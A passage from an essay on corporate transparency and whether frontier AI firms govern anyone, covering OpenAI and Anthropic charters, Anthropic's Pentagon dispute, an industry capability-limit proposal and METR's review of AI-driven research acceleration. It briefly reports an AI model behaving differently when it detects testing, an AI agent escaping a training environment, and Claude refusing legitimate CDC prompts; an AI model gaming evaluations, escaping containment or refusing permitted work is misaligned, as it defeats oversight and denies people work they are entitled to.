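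It also assumes a legislature that is able and willing to act. Teresa's government has not sent anyone to her district, and a government that profits from a company, as Britain's did from the East India Company, has a reason not to question it closely. No parliament has time to look into Omar's ban. The law should settle what a company must reveal, to whom and when, and the company should deal with individual cases. Until such a law exists, the company still owes people an account, but it will decide how much to say while having an interest in the outcome.

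### Information that people can act on

The third premise is only that people need information, which leaves open whether information is enough. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, treats it as only one condition of accountability, alongside a competent body that can demand a justification and impose consequences. The photograph will not help Omar if nobody can lift the ban.

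Australia's "Robodebt" scandal shows how much else people need. An automated system compared welfare payments with tax records and demanded money back. Suppose a woman claimed benefits for the first half of a year and earned A$26,000 in the second half. The system spread her earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so she appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming benefits, and she received a bill. Lazar uses the case to show why people need to know which rule a computer applies, since the government should not have used this one. But a woman who had seen only her own bill could hardly have worked out that the rule was at fault. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) lists what it took to expose the scheme: a whistleblower, press coverage, a social media campaign, class action lawsuits, an ombudsman, several Senate inquiries and a royal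 commission.

Cohen and Suzor therefore argue that the public can contest a company's decisions only when three conditions hold. People need to be able to organise, because few have the time or expertise to bring a complaint alone. Power within and around the company needs to be divided, so that people can apply pressure in more than one place. And people need information from sources the company does not control.

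AI companies have mostly offered public consultation instead. In 2023, for example, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model, Claude. Cohen and Suzor do not dismiss such exercises, but point out that the company chooses the questions and decides which answers are feasible. People have no way to object to anything that is not on the agenda.

Dividing power does not guarantee that those who hold it will explain their decisions. When the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, it did not give staff and investors clear reasons. Many of the staff threatened to resign, and he soon returned. Cohen and Suzor conclude that a body that can simply overrule another has little incentive to justify itself. They would prefer many people in secure positions, such as auditors and safety staff, who check one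 another and must rely on persuasion.

A company that decides what to publish also influences what outsiders look for. Cohen and Suzor cite evidence that the way platforms set up their archives of political advertisements affected what journalists covered during elections. They accept that outsiders will always depend partly on a company's own records, as bank regulators and aviation authorities do. They would supplement those records in several ways:

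- auditors who sell the company no other services, and whom it must replace from time to time;
- public databases where users can report what went wrong;
- a right to request documents, similar to freedom of information laws for governments;
- a way to challenge the company's claim that something is a trade secret.

### Too much, or too well rehearsed

A company can also publish more information than people can absorb. When OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in 2023, it published a technical report of about 100 pages and a further 60 pages on the model's risks. Lazar found both valuable, though they left out the data used and the model's size. They also showed that the model's behavior depends on so many layers of training and filtering that no single reader could follow them all. He thinks citizens can judge the system without doing so, much as someone can judge a trial without understanding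 the chemistry of a blood test, but they need to know which rules apply, who chose them and whether the system follows them.

Publicity can also change the behaviour it is meant to reveal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) describes the philosopher Jon Elster's hopeful theory that politicians who have to sound impartial in public may come to believe what they say. It also reports contrary evidence from Daniel Naurin, who found that industry lobbyists in the European Union appealed more to self-interest in public than behind closed doors. Publicity may also encourage shallow arguments that please a crowd.

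Testing raises a similar problem. Rost describes COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its developer keeps the method secret, but a reviewer with statistical training could assess it if a court forced the company to disclose it. Disclosure would be much less useful for an AI model that detects when it is being tested and behaves differently during the test, because even an honest report of the results would mislead readers.

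John Stuart Mill gave the best reason to keep relying on publicity even when audiences are inattentive or badly informed. He thought people behave better merely because they may have to defend themselves, even to a public that cannot judge them well. If Dale's managers know they may have to explain a ban, they will probably avoid bans they cannot think of a decent explanation for. This works only if some listeners, though not necessarily most, can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

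### Three audiences

Under this argument, a body owes information to the people it governs "or others acting for them", which leaves open who should receive it. One candidate is the state that grants the charter, which has a claim to inspect under the old idea of visitation. The state can compel answers, employ experts and keep information confidential. But informing the state does not by itself inform the people governed, as the East India Company's rule in Bengal showed.

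A second audience is the people subject to a body's rules, whom it can command or punish. A third, much larger audience is everyone whose interests its decisions affect. Omar is subject to Dale's rules, while residents who lose their local shop are only affected by Dale's decision.

Philosophers have discussed this difference mostly in connection with voting. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, state the common view that a person should have a say on a decision if and only if it affects her interests. The main rival view gives a say to everyone subject to the decision. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, argues that neither works as a general rule. A woman's choice of whom to marry deeply affects the suitors she rejects, but they get no vote. Candidates for a lectureship don't sit on the panel that chooses among them. Being subject to a decision doesn't always entitle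 someone to a vote either. A tenant may call the police to keep out an intruder without consulting him, and a teacher may set an exam without her pupils' approval. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, also finds both principles unsatisfactory.

Valentini thinks the effects of a decision usually matter more to how people should make it than to who should make it. For example, a woman choosing between suitors should be considerate of their feelings, even though the choice is hers.

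This helps the case for disclosure, because people can be entitled to know about a decision without being entitled to take part in it. A rejected candidate has no vote on the appointment, but she can reasonably ask whether the panel followed the criteria it advertised. Similarly, the residents who lose their shop may have no claim to see the board's papers, but they can expect Dale to tell them early enough to find another grocer, and to say whether it considered people without cars. Omar can ask for more, since Dale has accused and punished him.

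Valentini's discussion of the Brexit referendum adds another reason to treat some people as more than bystanders. As an Italian living in Britain in 2016, she felt more wronged by having no vote in the referendum than by having none in that year's American presidential election, although she thought the election had higher stakes for her. Part of her explanation is that Europeans had settled in Britain on certain terms, which the British were changing without them. Lucia could say something similar. She spent years gathering 40,000 followers under one set of rules, so the platform should at least warn her before it adopts another.

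Unlike most people, Lazar thinks that those who govern owe explanations first to the whole political community and only then to the individuals they make decisions about. If the cameras were right and Omar did steal a bottle of whisky, he may have no good complaint about the ban, but everyone else still has reason to ask whether Dale bans people by a fair method and who allowed it to. Lazar concludes that Dale should be able to explain its decisions when the community asks, and that explaining the system as a whole will often be enough.

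Lazar's argument supports informing the public about the system, which is a poor substitute for telling Omar why Dale banned him. If Dale showed a parliamentary committee that its cameras are right 99.9% of the time, the committee might be satisfied, but Omar could still be the one customer in a thousand they get wrong, so he needs to see his own file. The argument is also harder to apply to companies that operate across borders, because a platform's users in eighty countries do not form a political community that can ask for an explanation and act on it, as a town or a country does.

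### Rules, reasons, performance and plans

The duty also depends on what kind of information people want. Rules, reasons, performance and plans serve different purposes, and a company has different grounds for holding each of them back. Dale's camera system would produce all four:

| Kind of information | What Dale could reveal | What people can do with it | Best reason to limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
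| Rules | What leads to a ban, how long it lasts and how to appeal | Follow the rules or object to them | Thieves could exploit the finer details |
| Reasons | The evidence against Omar, and why Dale uses cameras at all | Show that a decision was mistaken | Other shoppers' privacy |
| Performance | How many people Dale bans, and how many appeals succeed | Judge the system as a whole | Figures may mislead without context |
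| Plans | Whether Dale will put cameras in its car parks | Object before it is too late | Rivals could react, and plans change |

The case for disclosing rules is the strongest, because people can't reliably follow a rule they don't know. Businesses sometimes object that people will cheat once they know how a system works. If Dale said exactly how closely a face must match a photograph, a shoplifter might learn how to avoid being recognized. Lazar accepts that some details should stay hidden for this reason, but he points out that Dale could still explain them to the public's representatives, who aren't trying to shoplift. Omar can know that Dale bans people for theft and that a camera identified him without knowing how close a match the system requires.

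A company can easily give a reason that played no part in its decision. If asked about the ban a month later, Dale's lawyers might find that Omar had once been rude to a cashier, which would have justified the ban but had nothing to do with it. Lazar therefore distinguishes a justification, which shows that a decision was permissible, from an explanation, which shows how and why somebody made it. An adequate explanation would identify the evidence, the rule, the people responsible and whoever gave them the authority to decide.

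Performance figures reveal problems that no individual case can. Lazar suggests changing a single feature that should not matter, such as a person's race, while keeping everything else as similar as possible, to see whether the decision changes. He also wants to know how easily small changes in conditions would alter a decision. If slightly dimmer lighting would have led the cameras to pick out another man, even a correct identification by Dale was lucky. Outsiders can check much of this without learning how the software works.

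The public has the weakest claim to know a company's plans, because plans change and rivals can exploit them. But of the four, only plans let people prevent a decision instead of complaining about it afterwards. How a company presents its plans also matters a great deal. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) criticises describing the development of highly capable AI as if it were bound to happen, and calls for public forums that treat each stage as a choice with alternatives. Similarly, if Dale published what extra guards would cost, instead of announcing that cameras are the future of shopping, its customers would have a basis for challenging the decision.

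A company can often reveal how it makes decisions without giving away what it knows. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that AI laboratories publish a map of who controls what and a register of important decisions. It calls this "governance information rather than capability information". A rival learns little about how to build a product from the name of the person who can halt its release. The distinction is less clear when the record of a decision also reveals something about the product. For example, a company that records a delay after a failed test tells its rivals that the test failed.

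### What a governing body may keep secret

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for secrets in 1795, holding that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. Police can keep the date of a raid secret, which the test seems to forbid if taken literally, while saying openly that they carry out surprise raids, on what grounds and with whose permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses similar examples to show that a particular secret may be acceptable if the policy behind it is open to debate.

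This approach can justify even very deep secrecy. American agencies sometimes refuse to say whether a document exists, because a yes or a no would reveal what it contains. Citizens can still debate when agencies should be allowed to give this answer. But a vague enough policy would permit almost any secret. "We withhold whatever would harm our legitimate interests" would cover both Dale's whisky prices and its knowledge that the cameras misidentify people. A usable policy has to name the kind of information, the harm revealing it would cause, someone independent who can check, and a date when the secrecy ends.

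In keeping with his view of corporations as franchise governments, Ciepley compares their trade secrets with state secrets and argues for wider protection of whistleblowers. In both companies and states, insiders promise to keep quiet, and the people who want a secret usually decide what counts as one, so they can hide wrongdoing as easily as legitimate secrets. But corporate secrecy is harder to justify. A state's secrets are supposed to protect its citizens, and in many democracies a committee of elected members can examine at least some of them. A trade secret protects a company's lead over its rivals, and it can last as long as the company can keep it.

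If companies govern people and keep secrets as states do, their employees may be the only ones who can tell those people about an abuse. In the United States, a 2016 law protects someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. But a company can misuse its power without breaking any law. Suppose an engineer at Dale discovers that the cameras do much worse with dark-skinned customers, and that managers have decided not to look into it. If no statute covers the matter, she has nothing illegal to report, and Omar won't find out about the problem.

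Wider protection would do some harm, because an employee can misread a document or expose a harmless secret that took years to develop. The law could avoid much of that harm by giving her an independent inspector to approach first, and protecting her if she goes to the press after the inspector has done nothing. Her reports would also help the inspector, who otherwise has to rely on what managers choose to hand over.

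Secrecy can protect the governed as well as those who govern them. Bruno argues in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* that democratic ideals impose duties of transparency on private as well as public bodies, but also permit concealment, including in deliberation and dissent. If Nadia and her colleagues are planning a petition about night shifts at Moor, they may keep it from their manager until they have enough signatures. Moor can't justify keeping the rota secret by pointing to their secrecy, since they have no power to change its hours.

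### A central bank, a weapons contractor and a private club

A central bank sets interest rates that affect almost every borrower and saver in the country. It keeps each decision secret until a fixed moment and then tells everyone at once, because anybody who knew an hour early could make a fortune. Whether it should publish its discussions is harder to decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that experts on a central bank's board are less likely to disagree openly when they know the public will read the record. A junior member worried about their career may not want to contradict a famous economist who has just spoken.

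Central banks should still make their reasons public. The US Federal Reserve publishes its decisions and votes promptly and its minutes a few weeks later, but it holds back full transcripts for about five years. The public can judge the policy while it still matters, and historians can eventually use the transcripts to judge the people who made it. Dale's board could do the same with its discussion of the cameras.

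A company that makes missiles for the army has a stronger case for secrecy, but not because it is private. It governs hardly anyone but its own employees, and the public has an interest in its work because of what the state does with the missiles. The closest parallel is Lazar's discussion of armies that use AI. An army does not have to explain itself to its enemies, but because it acts in its citizens' name and with their money, it owes their elected representatives an explanation in a secure room. Lazar insists that the need for secrecy does not weaken this duty.

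Suppose a contractor's missile has a fuse that fails in one test out of ten. The contractor should tell the defence ministry and a committee of legislators with security clearance, but it may keep the figure from newspapers because an enemy could read it there. That reason does not justify hiding that it charged the state twice for the same tests. If it marks the invoices secret too, one of its accountants should be able to take them to a cleared inspector without losing her job.

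A private club is at the other extreme. A sailing club with sixty members can tell them what it spends and why it expelled the treasurer, but it owes the rest of the town no disclosure, because outsiders are not subject to its rules and members who dislike them can sail elsewhere. But suppose the club buys the only slipway in the harbour and decides which fishermen may launch their boats. It now governs people who never joined. The fishermen can ask to see the rules for the slipway, the reasons when the club turns someone away, and a record of whom it has let launch, though they still have no claim to know what the members said about the treasurer.

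## Whether a frontier AI firm governs anyone

A frontier AI firm may govern some people and not others, much as a sailing club begins to govern outsiders when it buys the only slipway in the harbour. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are good test cases because both have charters that promise to benefit the public, and there are detailed public records of their disputes with governments.

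### What the charters promise

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit Delaware company whose charter names a benefit to the public. OpenAI's business took this form in October 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, gives its full name as Anthropic, PBC. Under the Delaware Code, directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter.

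The statute, as published in Justia's *§ 366. Periodic statements and third-party certification* (2023), also requires the company to report on its progress at least every two years, but only to its shareholders. According to Unit of Impact's *Delaware*, a guide for companies, the report must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, the facts under those standards and an assessment of the results. A company's charter or bylaws may require more frequent reports, publication or outside certification, but the statute does not, according to FindLaw's *§ 366. Periodic statements and third-party certification*.

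Suppose a teacher thinks that ChatGPT is harming her pupils. If she is right, OpenAI's directors should weigh the pupils' interests. But only investors are entitled to see the company's statement on whether it has delivered its public benefit, and Delaware lets only shareholders with a minimum stake sue over how the directors balanced competing interests. A concession theorist would find it odd that the teacher has neither right, since the public is supposed to receive the benefit.

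The benefits that AI firms promise are also far vaguer than the bridges that early charters called for. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, benefits all of humanity. No official could easily tell whether the company has kept to that mission.

### Attorneys general as visitors

OpenAI has to tell one state much more than Delaware's statute requires, because it began as a charity. A nonprofit founded in 2015 controlled the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025) recounts that OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum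 of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out the terms, which include the following:

- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them, for as long as it keeps a special class of shares.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore the shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
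- The company publishes a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year.
- Senior managers make themselves available to the attorney general's office every quarter. The nonprofit gives the office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission.

The attorney general may hire experts to review those changes at the nonprofit's expense. This looks much like visitation, the old right of a founder or the Crown to inspect a corporation. But the California Attorney General relied on charity law, under which the office protects assets dedicated to charitable purposes. Anthropic was never a charity, so California has no similar authority over it. Two firms with similar products and the same kind of Delaware charter therefore owe the state quite different amounts of information, for a reason unrelated to their power.

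People disagree about how much the nonprofit's control is worth. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that opposed the original plan, counts 20 concessions and calls the result a substantial improvement, though still contrary to the charitable mission. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The closest to an exception is the nonprofit's short-lived dismissal of Altman in 2023. The terms also let most directors sit on both boards, requiring only the committee's chair and, within a year, one other director to serve on the nonprofit's board alone. As a result, much of the supervision consists of directors checking their own decisions.

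The Long-Term Benefit Trust guards Anthropic's mission. Its members help choose the company's directors and have no financial stake in the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that the founders remain largely in charge through a special share and can, together with employees, overrule the Trust. He expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

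The charters therefore give both firms a public purpose that Ana's bakery lacks, but they do not give either firm anyone to govern. A company can promise to benefit humanity while having power only over the people who work for it.

### Staff

Like every employer, OpenAI and Anthropic give orders and can dismiss employees who disobey. Whether they are private governments in Anderson's sense depends on how much they treat those decisions as none of the workers' business.

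In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and the agreement forbade signers to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign even though he believed doing so would cost him most of his family's wealth.

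OpenAI was still trying to govern what these employees said after they had quit, even though Anderson's critics say that workers who dislike an employer's rules can leave. Altman answered that he was embarrassed by the terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Within days the company dropped the clause and released most former employees from it.

A California law in force since January 2026 bars frontier AI developers from punishing employees who work on the most serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise such concerns inside the company. Other employees must rely on general whistleblower law, which mostly protects people who report something illegal.

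Many of these employees have more power than Nadia, the supermarket cashier. Rivals want to hire them, and California does not enforce noncompete clauses. In 2023, OpenAI employees' threat to resign helped bring Altman back. Anthropic's employees hold shares, which is presumably how they could help the founders overrule the Trust. They also speak in public. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief that employees of OpenAI and Google filed in March 2026 in support of Anthropic, a competitor. They filed it in their personal capacities, just after OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

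The people who label training data for contractors have much less protection. Time magazine reported in 2023 that a contractor had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to read violent and sexual text for OpenAI. Their position is similar to that of Dale's subcontracted cleaner.

So both firms govern their staff. Since 2024 OpenAI has done so less privately, but a well-paid engineer who disagrees with a decision to release a model still has no vote on it as an employee. If her main protection is that other firms want to hire her, she will lose it when they stop hiring.

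### Users

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users. To govern those people, and not just serve them, a firm must make rules, judge whether users have broken them, and impose penalties. Such governing matters more the harder it is for users to leave.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish usage policies that forbid using their models for such things as fraud or making weapons. Both can suspend accounts, and OpenAI's terms let a suspended user appeal, but only to OpenAI. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) also describes safeguards in the commercial version of Claude that look for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Anthropic decides what counts as harmful. Both companies therefore govern their users to some degree.

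Frontier AI firms also write documents that describe how their models should behave, and use these in training. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Both put the company's own rules first, then the instructions of a business that builds a product on the model, then the user's requests. For example, an airline can tell the model behind its help desk to discuss only flights, and the model will then politely refuse a passenger's request for a poem. But the airline can't override the AI company's rule against helping a passenger make a bomb.

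Such a refusal differs from a suspension because the passenger has not broken a rule and nobody has punished her. Lazar would still call the refusal an exercise of power, but it is closer to a bookshop choosing what to stock than to a government ruling people.

Some refusals do more harm than that. In 2025, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the ordinary version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A biology student with the same questions would probably have had no one at Anthropic to ask for help.

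Most users can leave quite easily. Suppose Lucia writes her lamp descriptions with ChatGPT, and OpenAI suspends her by mistake. She may lose some saved conversations, but she can open an account with Anthropic or Google the same afternoon. Losing her 40,000 followers would have been far worse. Priya, a programmer who sells a tutoring app built on OpenAI's model, has more to lose. She might need weeks to adapt the app to another model and retest all its lessons while her 5,000 pupils waited, but she would keep them.

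Switching to another AI company helps less when the companies have similar rules. A researcher who looks for security flaws in hospital software may find that every leading model refuses the same request, because each company worries about helping criminals. She could download a model and run it herself, but it would probably be less capable. No single company governs her, but she has no good way to avoid the rule they share.

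OpenAI therefore governs most of its users only as a restaurant governs its diners, who can easily go elsewhere. It has more power over a few of them, and that number will grow if people let one company's model keep their records, run their accounts and learn their habits until switching becomes difficult.

### The Pentagon and two limits

Anthropic had less control over how the Pentagon used Claude than over how an ordinary subscriber did. American defence agencies had a special version, Claude Gov. Its monitoring could not interfere with the model, and Anthropic could not see the monitoring results or the agencies' prompts. The usage policy for defence work allowed some uses that the commercial policy did not, such as offensive cyber operations. The defence policy always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI would fight without human control.

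In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

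Anthropic refused. On the 27th, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Trump and Hegseth described the dispute as a private company's attempt to overrule an elected government. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This is a serious democratic argument. Voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance, and Congress can ban it, but nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. An official also said that in one meeting Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the Department called for permission in real time. An officer could then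 have had to wait for the company's permission in the middle of an operation.

Anthropic said it had declined to sell a product for two purposes. Amodei wrote that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier, and Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A company that refuses to sell its product for certain military uses does not take command of the military by doing so.

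Most of the facts support Anthropic's reading. The company set limits, but it had no technical means to enforce them and could not see whether the Department respected them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Department was using it. The Department could also stop using Claude, though removing it from the Department's systems would take up to 180 days. Of the signs that a company governs outsiders, only rule-making was clearly present, and the rules were terms the customer was free to reject.

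Hegseth's reading is stronger for later versions of Claude. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and held that the Department cannot rely on AI "trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). A military that plans around one company's models depends on what the company decides to train next. The majority described a "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down during operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). But this is a reason to have several suppliers, and the Department said it had them.

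The Department was the party in the dispute that gave orders and punished disobedience. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the California court held that the government was free to choose another vendor, but that it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for the company's criticism and had denied it a hearing before imposing the penalties.

In September the Washington court ruled the other way, by two votes to one, on a separate designation under a broader law. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority thought Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant, that the Department had excluded it for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions, and that in an urgent case a hearing could come afterwards. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor who openly enforced restrictions that the government disliked. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear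 the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November Morse thought the full court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Whichever court is right about the law, a government that can do this to a supplier is not governed by that supplier. The dispute affected the Americans whom the Department might have watched, but they had no part in it. Anthropic's limit would have given them some protection, but they had no claim to it. If the company had dropped that limit along with the others, they could have done no more about it than Teresa could about the closed clinic.

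### A limit for the whole industry

Hegseth could point to other vendors only because they had not insisted on the same terms. If all the leading companies had insisted on them, the Department would have had to accept the terms, compel the companies to change them or do without their products. Agreements among AI firms therefore deserve closer scrutiny than any single firm's policy.

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed such an agreement, though about capability rather than military use. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises its two principles. AI companies would limit how far superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, may exceed human ability, and would loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each limit, a company would have to show adequate safeguards.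 The proposed measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

Altman and Brockman want shared rules because a cautious company would otherwise fall behind. They say OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment, and that the pause hurt it competitively. Anthropic seems to be in the same position, since Mowshowitz concludes from its filing that the company will not slow development unless the whole industry does.

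This is close to political CSR, but it lacks the independent inspectors and the votes for outside groups that the Forest Stewardship Council has. Constantin points out that the OpenAI proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if a company broke it. Moriarty and Hussain would object that the companies would be supervising themselves.

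It would be unfair to treat the proposal as an attempt to take over this decision. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, and in September Altman asked the UN Security Council for standards that countries would share. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which contains the proposal, also grants that competition "gives people choice" and helps prevent a concentration of power. An agreement to hold back would reduce that choice. People might well prefer this, just as most of us are glad that airlines do not compete by skipping repairs. But aviation authorities, rather than the airlines, set the rules on repairs.

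For now the proposal governs nobody, because it binds no other company. If the leading firms adopted it and punished those who broke it, they would be governing one another, as a medieval guild governed its members. Everyone else would receive no orders but would still live with the resulting limits. They would have a strong claim to a say in those limits, since they could not avoid them by going to a competitor.

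### The case that AI firms do not govern

Someone could use the same events to argue that calling a frontier AI firm a government is an exaggeration, and that it is more like a large business with many people watching it. Users switch between ChatGPT and its rivals whenever they like. The Pentagon found other suppliers. Two state attorneys general made OpenAI rewrite its plans, and a legislature changed what the company may do to employees who report dangers.

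That is mostly right about users and the Pentagon, but the firms may still govern their staff. As González-Ricoy argued, a state can limit what an employer does without giving its workers any control over it. A new statute about catastrophic risks also does not protect an engineer whose manager dismisses her over an ordinary quarrel.

The hardest cases concern people who have never used an AI model but could be harmed by one. The people OpenAI's agent might have harmed after it escaped in September had not agreed to anything. Many critics would say that a company rules people when it takes such risks on their behalf.

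But a company can impose a risk on people without governing them. Suppose a mining company builds a dam that would flood the village below if it failed, and moving away would be a hardship for everyone there. The company still does not tell the villagers what to do or punish them for disobeying. They need strict inspections, an early warning and full compensation whether or not anyone calls the company a government. The same is true of people whom an AI model could harm.

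A critic may reply that deciding which dangers other people must live with is what governments do when they license dams. That is a good reason for such decisions to be public. A company that builds without a licence commits a serious wrong by making a decision that belonged to the public, but it is not giving the public orders. To remedy this, lawmakers must take the decision back, which they can do only if they know what the company is building. The greater the possible harm, the stronger their reason to find out, even if the company never governs anyone outside its own offices.

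The answer would change if people could no longer refuse to deal with a model. Suppose a city used Claude to decide who gets housing benefit, and Claude turned down Omar's application. The city would be responsible for the decision, but part of the reasoning would come from rules Anthropic had written for Claude's behaviour. Omar could not take his application to a rival model, and the official who told him the result might know no more about those rules than he did.

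## What each theory would require a frontier AI firm to disclose

Lawmakers can't decide how much danger an AI company may impose on the public unless they know what it is building and how fast. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, an unusually close look at the company's speed through eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR published its conclusions in November, after Anthropic had removed most of the evidence behind them. Theories of the corporation differ on who should have seen that evidence.

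### What METR found

AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones. If each model speeds up work on its successor, progress could soon become too fast for the people who are supposed to supervise it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the increase came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

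METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines results from many tests. In the year since October 2025, scores on this index have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other calculations gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times. METR also guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

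A reader with only the index can't tell why METR settled on two when the same scores are compatible with a much smaller increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that persuaded the team. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

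According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold confidential details that might help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of the company's safety policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he defended them for the same reason and said the details were commercially sensitive.

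### Who learned what, and when

Anthropic's employees knew first, because they use new models before the public does, including some that are never released. In informal polls in October, they guessed on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. These guesses loosely measure how busy people feel and are weak evidence of how quickly the company produces better models.

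On 14 August, Anthropic published a cautious version of a report on the risks of its models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the company's claim that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR later read a private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

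The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for it. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). But they thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. They also found that the public version of Anthropic's report "overall understates" the acceleration (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

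Anthropic did release some figures between August and November. Documentation for a model released in September put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Investors learned about the threshold in stages. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October, and by 3 November it had filed an amended version with new text on AI safety (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That week, Cotra noted, the company said in the filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. On 10 November, Anthropic said in another amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. These filings are public, but few people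 read them except prospective investors.

METR's assessment came 83 days after the August report. At twice its old speed, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in five and a half months.

### Officials

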